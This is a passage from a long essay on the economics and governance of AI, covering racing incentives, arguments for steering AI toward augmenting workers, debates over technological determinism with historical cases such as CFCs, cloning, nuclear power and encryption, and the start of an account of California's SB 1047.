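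Competition between rivals is the biggest problem for the idea of a best speed. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion from 2019, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. That weakens the hope that countries will become safer as they grow richer, since they may still refuse to give up their weapons. Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole would. Making AI safer could then encourage them to launch it sooner, which might cancel part of the safety gain.

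A developer also cannot wait 11 years if a competitor will launch in two. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when somebody catches up. He puts that lead at a few months, so any longer wait would need an agreement between competitors or governments. A separate group of models covers their incentives to race.

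## The case for redirecting AI toward workers, 2019 to 2026

Models of the best speed for AI mostly treat its uses as fixed. In Jones's first model, for example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and it doesn't matter who receives the money. Several economists who study work think this overlooks the main problem with AI's direction, which is that companies aim AI at doing what people already do, when the same effort could produce tools that make people more valuable. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, writes that the solution is to remove the excess incentives for replacing workers, rather than to slow technology down.

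### How automation can raise or lower pay

The argument relies on a model of work that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, applied to American industries. It treats production as a list of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. A firm uses a machine for a task if

R/ψ_k < w/ψ_ℓ

Here R is the hourly cost of the machine, w is the hourly wage, and ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are the numbers of units that the machine and the worker complete in an hour. A worker who earns $24 and completes four units costs $6 a unit. A machine that costs $30 and completes six units costs $5 a unit, so it takes over the task.

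Automation displaces workers, which reduces demand for labour. But cheaper production also leaves people with more to spend, some of it on things other people make, so higher productivity increases demand for labour. Technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as installing fibre-optic cable. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this effect reinstatement, because it brings people back into production.

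Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each receiving 1% of all spending, and people do 60 of them, so total pay is 60% of output. The table compares three technologies, with wages and machine prices fixed. Two are machines that take over the same six tasks from people. The third is a tool that gives people six new tasks, which replace six that machines did.

| Change | Tasks people do | Output | Total pay |
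|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Machine that does six tasks 5% more cheaply | 54 | 1,003 | 542 |
| Machine that does six tasks 90% more cheaply | 54 | 1,148 | 620 |
| Tool that creates six tasks and adds as much output as the first machine | 66 | 1,003 | 662 |

The first machine is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology. It is just good enough for firms to buy, so it displaces as many people as the excellent machine but creates almost no new wealth to employ them elsewhere. In this example, a machine has to cut costs by about 83% before total pay recovers. Even then, the people who used to do the six tasks may be worse off while others gain.

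Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew less. They infer these effects from industry data on wages and output, since nobody directly counts tasks. New work clearly matters in the long run. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

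### Taxes that favour machines

If firms always chose the cheapest method and prices reflected true costs, so-so machines would do little harm to the economy as a whole. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that taxes distort those prices. They estimate that the effective American tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform, partly because firms could deduct the cost of machines from their profits sooner.

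Suppose a task takes either $100 of a worker's time or $110 of machinery. If a 25.5% tax is added to the cost of labor and a 5% tax to the cost of machinery, the worker costs the firm $125.50 and the machine $115.50. The firm saves $10 by automating, although the machine uses $10 more of the economy's resources.

The study's ideal tax rates are 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by about 4% and labour's share of national income by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption. If those rates are politically impossible, the study recommends a tax of about 10% on machines that do tasks where people still have an advantage, which would raise employment by about 1.1%.

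These results depend heavily on how investors respond to taxes. The study assumes that a 1% increase in the share of returns that investors keep leads them to supply 0.65% more capital. Eric Zwick, an economist who formally discussed the study, cited estimates about ten times larger or more. Robert Hall suggested that if the supply of capital were infinitely responsive, the ideal tax on it would be only about 10%. Acemoglu replied that the best studies estimate the response at about 0.7, though he accepted that the figure is very uncertain.

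Zwick also pointed out that when tax breaks led American firms to buy more equipment, employment in the affected areas held steady or rose. ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates and warned that taxing machinery more would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that shop staff replaced by self-checkout machines can do other useful work. The case for taxing labour less is therefore stronger than the case for taxing machines much more.

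### Researchers and managers who aim at imitation

Brynjolfsson finds a second bias in the goals of AI research. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and many researchers have pursued human-like intelligence ever since. Imitation is a convenient goal because a professor who assigns a student something people can already do knows that the task is possible and useful.

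Managers have similar reasons. Labour is the largest cost at most companies, and it is easier to put a machine into one step of an existing process and measure the saving than to redesign the business. Brynjolfsson gives the example of bookselling. Replacing bookshop cashiers with robots would have cut costs a little, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

He also imagines that the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against judging technology only by the labour it saves. It is a weaker argument against human-like AI as a research goal, since a machine with a scientist's abilities could presumably help invent the medicine.

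The "trap" in his title is political. People whose work is indispensable can insist on a share of what they produce. Once machines can replace them, they depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners, who gain the power to keep them dependent as they grow richer.

### Automation as a bargaining tool

An employer can profit from a machine that makes production less efficient. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year after other costs, and $40 million of that goes to the workers who make it as extra pay, because their knowledge is hard to replace. Shareholders get the remaining $60 million. A machine that anyone can operate would reduce the total to $90 million but cut the extra pay to $10 million. Shareholders would then get $80 million, so they would favour the machine even though it destroys $10 million of value a year.

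Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also worry about AI that monitors workers. A call-centre company in Colombia used cameras in employees' homes. Its software recorded people as idle if they stopped typing and sent managers pictures of anyone who ate at their desk. A firm that can enforce effort this way has less reason to encourage it with good pay.

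None of this proves that most AI development has the wrong aim. The 2026 paper relies on anecdotal evidence for that claim and states that no authoritative estimates exist. It also discusses the possibility that tools for assisting workers are simply less profitable or harder to build.

### What happened to the weavers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use a thousand years of history to dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better machines automatically raise wages. Their best-known case is the British textile industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which at first increased the demand for weavers. Factories then took over weaving, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. The mills needed little of the weavers' skill and mainly hired children and unmarried women at low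 pay.

British wages eventually rose, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to new tasks in engineering, railways and offices, and to trade unions and political reforms that gave workers more power. The machines made those gains possible, as an optimist could reply, but the gains came too late for a weaver who lost most of his income in 1820.

New work also does not always suit the people who need it. Between 1940 and 1980, new specialties appeared in roughly the same kinds of job that Americans already had, including skilled factory and clerical work. After 1980, automation removed many of those jobs, while much of the new work required a degree. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. It is less clear how much of that fall automation caused. Zwick found that the link between an industry's exposure to automation and its job losses was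 not especially pronounced, and he considered the evidence on foreign trade stronger.

### What AI has done at work so far

The best evidence that AI can help workers comes from single workplaces. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed comparisons between agents with and without it. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

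In 2024, a delivery platform in China gave deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers a simpler tool, a chatbot that turned their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Couriers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, so those who were deaf or hard of hearing had completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. With the chatbot, their reviews drew level with those of other couriers, and their overall performance became better, probably because they had more experience.

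Neither study shows what happens to employment across an occupation. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from America's largest payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall, and the losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

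Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, and about 8% said that chatbots had created new tasks for them.

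The two findings are compatible, because employers may stop hiring beginners long before they cut existing staff's pay. The American result could partly reflect other changes, such as a slump in technology hiring. Both studies mostly cover chatbots, not the agents of 2026 that can complete twelve-hour tasks, so they are weak evidence that effects will stay small.

People use AI differently depending on how they access it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface involved handing a task over to Claude, compared with about half of conversations in its chat app.

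### The proposals

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate it with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides even untrained people through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and it is the only one that clearly benefits workers without harming others, because the field is new and has almost nobody to displace.

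Some real tools resemble the second. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers suggests repairs from photographs and past cases, and it has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. The paper predicts that it will increase demand for these workers' skills but includes no data on their wages.

The paper proposes nine policies, and the most practical rely on money governments already spend. Public insurance pays for about 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of school spending. Officials could buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, or pay more for care that nurses provide with its help. Such incentives have worked before. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

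Governments would also need more AI experts of their own. They could fund research on how people and AI work together, and offer prizes for successful tools so that officials would not have to choose a design in advance. Other proposals would equalise taxes on labour and machines, restrict mergers, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and let people control the use of their work as training data. A final proposal would relax licensing rules, so that a nurse with good tools could do some of a doctor's work.

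In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz propose judging an invention by whether it makes labour more useful, how much labour goes into the goods it affects, and how well paid the affected workers are. An assistant that helps low-paid carers would do well on all three criteria. Inventors could apply this test voluntarily, but a government that based taxes on it would have to make difficult predictions.

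### Whether anyone can tell the tools apart

Lawrence Katz, the other economist who discussed the 2020 tax study, doubted that officials could identify which investments replace workers. Driverless lorries might create new markets and more local delivery jobs by making transport cheaper, even though they look like so-so automation because they remove drivers and save a modest amount. He cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries with foreign competitors, where firms that did not automate might have lost business.

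Zwick expected companies to relabel their machines to avoid an automation tax. An earlier tax break for equipment had already produced a profession of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as equipment. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and are too unpredictable for Washington to plan.

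Acemoglu agreed that more thought was needed about whether an automation tax would be practical, but said that correct taxes on labour and capital would make one unnecessary. Equal tax rates do not require anyone to classify machines. Brynjolfsson likewise prefers broad support for training to rules about particular technologies. These replies answer the objection well for tax policy, but a hospital system that wants to buy pro-worker AI still has to decide which products count as pro-worker.

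In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans thinks the definition is confused. Expertise earns more when it is scarce, so a tool that spreads expertise can make it less valuable. By that standard, universal schooling was bad for the few people who could already read, yet nobody calls education anti-worker. He also objects that the nine policies are not obviously connected to a specific market failure. His schooling example is a good reason not to judge a tool by its effect on established experts. The proposal to relax licensing suggests that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would often accept losses for those experts too. The objection about market failure fits some policies better than others, since equal tax rates address a measured distortion.

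The same model can also assist one person and replace another. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede this when they compare an assistant for cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is similar, but the assistant is meant to support workers' independence and the app to control them. They cannot say which use will be more profitable. They reply that pro-worker AI is a way of using technology, not a separate kind of it. If so, purchasing and workplace rules can influence AI's direction, but telling laboratories to build different general models would achieve little.

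### Sharing the money instead

A government could let firms automate freely and compensate the people who lose out. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, showed that under plausible conditions taxes could provide this compensation without discouraging production. In the earlier table, the machine that cuts costs by 90% adds 148 units of output, compared with three for the tool that creates new tasks. If taxes could move money at no cost, everyone could be better off with the machine than with the tool.

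Brynjolfsson doubts that those who gain from AI would compensate those who lose. Economists once recommended free trade with the promise that governments would compensate the workers it harmed, and in his view the winners broke that promise as they gained power. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) add that paid work may have value apart from the income it provides. National taxes also do little for workers in other countries who are replaced by an American system. But if the political system can't deliver compensation, it may also be unable to steer AI against the interests of the companies that sell it.

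The last objection is that general AI may leave no human tasks to protect. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider general AI distant and call it foolish to plan as if its arrival were certain. They also argue that an automated system must be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful without being reliable. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time, so it needs a person to check it. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 98% of the time, and the person would add much less.

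A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone already provides some evidence of this problem. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Collaboration may therefore be a temporary stage for some jobs, although designers could find better ways for people to contribute.

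Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) build this possibility into their model in a new version of their paper on steering. Steering is worth more where safety nets work badly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering at first increases, because there is more to protect. Past a critical point, the benefit declines and the best policy relies more on redistribution. Steering then aims less at making workers productive and more at improving people's lives directly. A tool that helped nurses keep patients healthier would be worth supporting on either side of that point, even if it eventually reduced the need for nurses.

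## Whether technology can be steered at all

Redirecting AI toward better uses makes sense only if people can choose what AI becomes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny that people have this choice in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They think the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is a false one, because an agent able to do a whole job will be worth far more than a tool, so somebody will build it. In their view, people can decide only whether to hurry. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from reaching the valley floor.

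Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", no matter what anyone chooses. This is a strong form of technological determinism. Their argument relies on history and economics, which makes it easier to test than the similar conclusion effective accelerationists draw from physics.

### The evidence for a fixed path

Inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do. By their estimate, the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI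 trained GPT-4 two years later.

Separate civilisations have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues add that some technologies offer rewards too large to refuse. They argue that a country that rejected AI would soon fall far behind the others, so they expect every attempt to forgo it to fail.

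Duplicate inventions show that no single inventor is indispensable, but they are weaker evidence that policy cannot matter. Suppose ten teams are working independently on an invention, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding in any given year. The first success takes 1.1 years on average. If one team quits, the average wait grows by only about two weeks, but if nine quit, it grows to five years. A law, a funding decision or a professional taboo can affect all the teams at once. Individual choices also matter more when few people have the necessary skills. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that Meta reportedly had to offer a single AI researcher $1.5 billion.

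The order of inventions is less fixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nobody could have built an electric light before learning to generate electricity, but many technologies do not depend on each other and could have come in a different order. Sandberg describes some inventions as "sleeping beauties" that were feasible long before anyone made the effort. Engineers had built most of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine by 1991, and the workshops of his own time could probably have done the same. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, far fewer people in the Americas might have died of European diseases.

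Drago adds that people in Mesoamerica made wheeled toys but never wheeled carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for about 1,500 years. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the wheels and gears eventually arrived. Drago calls this kind of argument unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always wait longer, or decide afterwards that a neglected technology offered no decisive advantage. His objection is fair unless determinists say in advance which technologies are decisive.

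Barnett and colleagues name one, nuclear weapons, and the great powers all built them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today only nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Many countries relied on an ally's weapons instead, and enriching uranium in secret is difficult. The bomb's overwhelming military advantage ensured that somebody would build it, but some countries that could have built it did not.

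*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the Mechanize argument leaves out how humanity's capacity to act together could change. It is reasonable to hope that this capacity will improve over a century, but that hope is less help to someone who expects advanced AI within a few years.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, a more careful version of the claim that technological development is inevitable. It holds that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The main reason to believe it is that general progress makes neglected routes to a capability easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

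Bostrom identified two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued.

The conjecture is as consistent with a capability arriving in 2030 as in 2130, and Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward. He also thinks the results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, and chance. People may obtain a capability and never use it. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and still want protective technologies to come first, as Bostrom does.

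Permanent bans are especially hard to sustain. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, and cheaper equipment would tend to raise the yearly risk. A ban that eventually fails can still allow time to develop defences, and Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible.

### What planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to steering does not depend on technology's course being inevitable. His essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the source of Andreessen's point that prices gather scattered knowledge better than a planner can. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for it.

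Planning the direction of invention is even harder, because much of the knowledge it requires does not exist yet. An official could not say which battery design will be best in 20 years without first doing most of the research.

The writer Virginia Postrel extended this argument in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which Toner (2025), in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, applies to AI. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Dynamists do not oppose all rules. Postrel wants rules that do the following:

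- let people act on their own knowledge
- apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways
- allow commitments that people can understand and enforce
- protect criticism, competition and feedback
- provide a framework in which people can set up more specific rules of their own.

Determinists and dynamists both argue against steering technology, but their arguments conflict. If the path is fixed, as determinists hold, a planner's mistakes hardly matter, because society will end up in the same place. Those mistakes matter a great deal if the path is open, but then steering is possible. Hayek's argument also counts against confident forecasts from entrepreneurs, including the forecast that full automation will beat every alternative.

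The knowledge argument works best against governments that try to pick winners. Suppose a battery could use any of ten designs, one of which is much better than the rest. A committee with a 30% chance of picking it will probably fail, while ten firms that each try a different design will find it. But competition is dangerous when a trial could cause irreversible disaster, as in a search for the most contagious virus. If each of ten independent trials carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%.

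### Toner's attempt to reconcile dynamism with safety

Toner, the former OpenAI director, agrees that parts of the AI safety movement are stasist. Many of its members long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and perhaps that one would be ideal. In 2023 some pushed for governments to require a licence to train frontier models. Toner co-organised workshops on how licensing could work and concluded that it was not feasible, at least then. She particularly dislikes a paper in which Bostrom considers real-time worldwide surveillance as protection against an invention that would otherwise destroy civilisation.

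She also thinks critics of these proposals overlook the problem they are meant to solve. In her view, dynamism requires human agency, so a world in which AI systems invented and traded while people were dead or powerless would not be dynamic, even if its economy were busy. AI takeover therefore threatens what dynamists value, and so does a small group using AI to seize power. A plan that prevented AI takeover by putting such a group in power would also fail.

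Toner favours transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits because they give people better information and make companies' promises more credible. She values open models for the research and experiments they permit, but favours some precautionary friction before companies release the most capable ones. She also supports differential technological development, though she finds it hard to reconcile with Postrel's rules.

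So dynamists and safety advocates can share a goal, but they may still disagree about means. If only central control could prevent a catastrophe, transparency would not be enough. Toner answers that even if a few technologies are purely destructive, how dangerous many others are probably depends on the society around them, so treating every threat as the worst kind would sacrifice freedom for nothing. She may be right, but she is judging technologies nobody has invented yet, which Hayek thought people do badly. She admits that she does not really have solutions.

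### Ozone, cloning and nuclear power

Historical cases are a better test of whether people can turn down a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists many candidates the group has not studied, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone.

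CFCs were useful in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop using them almost completely by 1996, and poorer countries to do the same by 2010. The world has since eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

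People still had refrigerators because manufacturers switched to other chemicals. A few large companies dominated production, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Scientists could also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Some of the replacement chemicals strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

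Human reproductive cloning is a weaker example of successful steering. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep and the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of people. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two cloned monkeys, born after 79 embryos were transferred into 21 surrogate mothers. There is still no confirmed human clone. Sandberg attributes this to low demand. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Both explanations are plausible, and neither gives reason to expect the bans to survive if cloning became safe and profitable.

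Nuclear power offered larger and more immediate gains, and countries made opposite choices about it. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors, following a programme that its government announced without parliamentary debate after the 1973 oil crisis. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010, decided to phase them out after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and closed the last ones in April 2023.

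US regulators never banned nuclear reactors, but they kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how this reinforced itself. Reactors might have become cheaper as more were built, as solar panels did, so limiting construction also kept them expensive.

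Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to refuse because coal and gas could replace it. Those fuels could replace the electricity, but refusing nuclear power still did harm. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, while the benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth $0.2 billion. Countries can therefore hold a technology back for decades despite great losses, and can do so for poor reasons.

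AI Impacts is unsure how far its cases show people resisting temptation, because it is often unclear who could have captured the gains. One example is geoengineering that would reflect sunlight to cool the planet. The group roughly estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments, but no company could have sold the cooler climate. AI companies expect to capture far more of the value they create.

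### Solar panels and secret codes

Solar power is a case of deliberate acceleration. Panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976, in today's money, and less than 40 cents by 2019. Governments subsidised solar power while it was still expensive. Germany's law of 2000 guaranteed people who installed panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. The resulting demand encouraged manufacturers to expand, especially in China, and by 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity.

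Drago considers renewable energy one of the clearest examples of steering. If solar panels had not become cheap until 2060, the world would have emitted much more carbon dioxide first. The timing therefore mattered even if, as a determinist could argue, panels would have become cheap eventually because inventors had made the first practical cell in 1954 and satellites already used them.

The American attempt to control strong encryption failed. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years under arms-export law. Companies could generally export only software with weak 40-bit keys, one of which a French student broke in eight days in 1995, using about 120 computers. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000. The controls delayed strong encryption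 in ordinary products, but they also left a weakness that researchers found in 2015, when many websites still accepted export-grade keys that attackers could break.

| Technology | Result | Could users get the benefit another way? | Who could build it? | Could outsiders see violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Substituted almost everywhere | Yes, within a few years | A few large chemical companies and some smaller ones | Yes, by sampling the air |
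| Human cloning | No confirmed case so far | Mostly, through fertility treatment | Skilled laboratories | Not easily |
| Nuclear power | Stopped or delayed in some countries, built in others | Yes, from coal and gas | Governments and large utilities | Yes |
| Solar panels | Brought forward | They were themselves the substitute | Many manufacturers | No ban to violate |
| Strong encryption | Delayed for some years, then widespread | No | Any good programmer | Rarely |

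These cases count against the strong determinist claim about order. They are consistent with the weaker claim that people will not permanently give up a uniquely valuable technology, because every lasting restriction in the table applied to a technology that had a substitute or was in little demand.

The knowledge argument is also stronger in a modest form. The Montreal Protocol capped the total damage from groups of chemicals and left companies to work out what to use instead. Officials therefore had to understand the harm but not the remedy. Planners who chose the technology themselves had mixed results. The French state built a successful fleet of ordinary reactors, but its large fast-breeder reactor, Superphénix, closed in 1998 after years of faults.

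Frontier AI looks easier to police than encryption because it is trained in large data centres, but AI Impacts warns that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. If one dangerous system could threaten the whole world, even rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. A finished model is also much easier to copy than to create. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that draws on the AI Impacts cases, argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading.

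### If adoption sets the pace

How people use AI may be easier to steer than what laboratories invent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also class electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

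Their prediction rests on the difference between invention and diffusion. A company has to turn a new capability into a product, and its customers then have to change how they work, often while meeting regulations. Electricity spread slowly in this way. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1920. Owners had to redesign whole factories to get the full benefit.

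Suppose a medical AI takes two years to invent and 20 years to spread through hospitals. Doubling the speed of invention brings the full benefit forward by one year, while cutting the time to spread by a quarter brings it forward by five. Hospitals, insurers and regulators therefore have more influence over the result than the laboratory does, and they have years to correct mistakes. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy.

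Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism partly because a technology's effects arise from how people use it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. Their doubts about prediction are close to Hayek's, and lead them to recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody foresaw.

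Kapoor and Narayanan conceded, however, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called their original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted its account of slow effects on jobs but worried more about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

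They still oppose relying on restricted access to the most capable models. They estimated that openly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions could delay wider access to similar capabilities by only that long. For a longer delay, a government might need to license models, limit what researchers publish and keep extending its powers as capabilities grew. They would rather fund better security at schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help defenders regardless of who the attacker is. They accept that even a few months could help defenders who were ready to use the time.

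The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI would not need drastic policy interventions, but by November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still expect human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed. They call the view that superintelligence will remove such limits "technological determinism", and they want evidence on recursive self-improvement.

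The evidence Narayanan and Kapoor had published by then was mixed. *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, that concludes agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. By that month, though, OpenAI's agents were already putting in more workdays than its research staff. Agents can speed up AI research a great deal before they can run it alone, and AI companies adopt their own products with few of the obstacles a hospital faces.

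Advanced agents could also speed up diffusion elsewhere. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, but an agent that can use existing software and follow ordinary instructions could fit into an office much as a new employee does. The technical part of adoption might then take weeks. The remaining delays would be those that people choose to impose, such as a hospital's decision to keep a doctor responsible for each diagnosis, and competition would create pressure to shorten those too.

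## Acceleration as United States policy, 2024 to mid-2026

Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 listed no laws to pass or repeal, but two months later his firm, a16z, announced that it would fund politicians who shared its views. The first big fight over AI rules came in 2024 in California, home to most of the leading AI companies. By the end of 2025, the federal government had made it official policy to resist such rules.

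### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to run safety tests (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024) and send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled. Congress had passed nothing similar, so the bill would in effect have set a national standard.

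The dispute did not follow party lines. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta, a16z and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Few start-ups spend $100 million training a single model, but many build products on models that larger companies release for free. Opponents feared that those companies would stop releasing models if they could be held liable for what others did with them.

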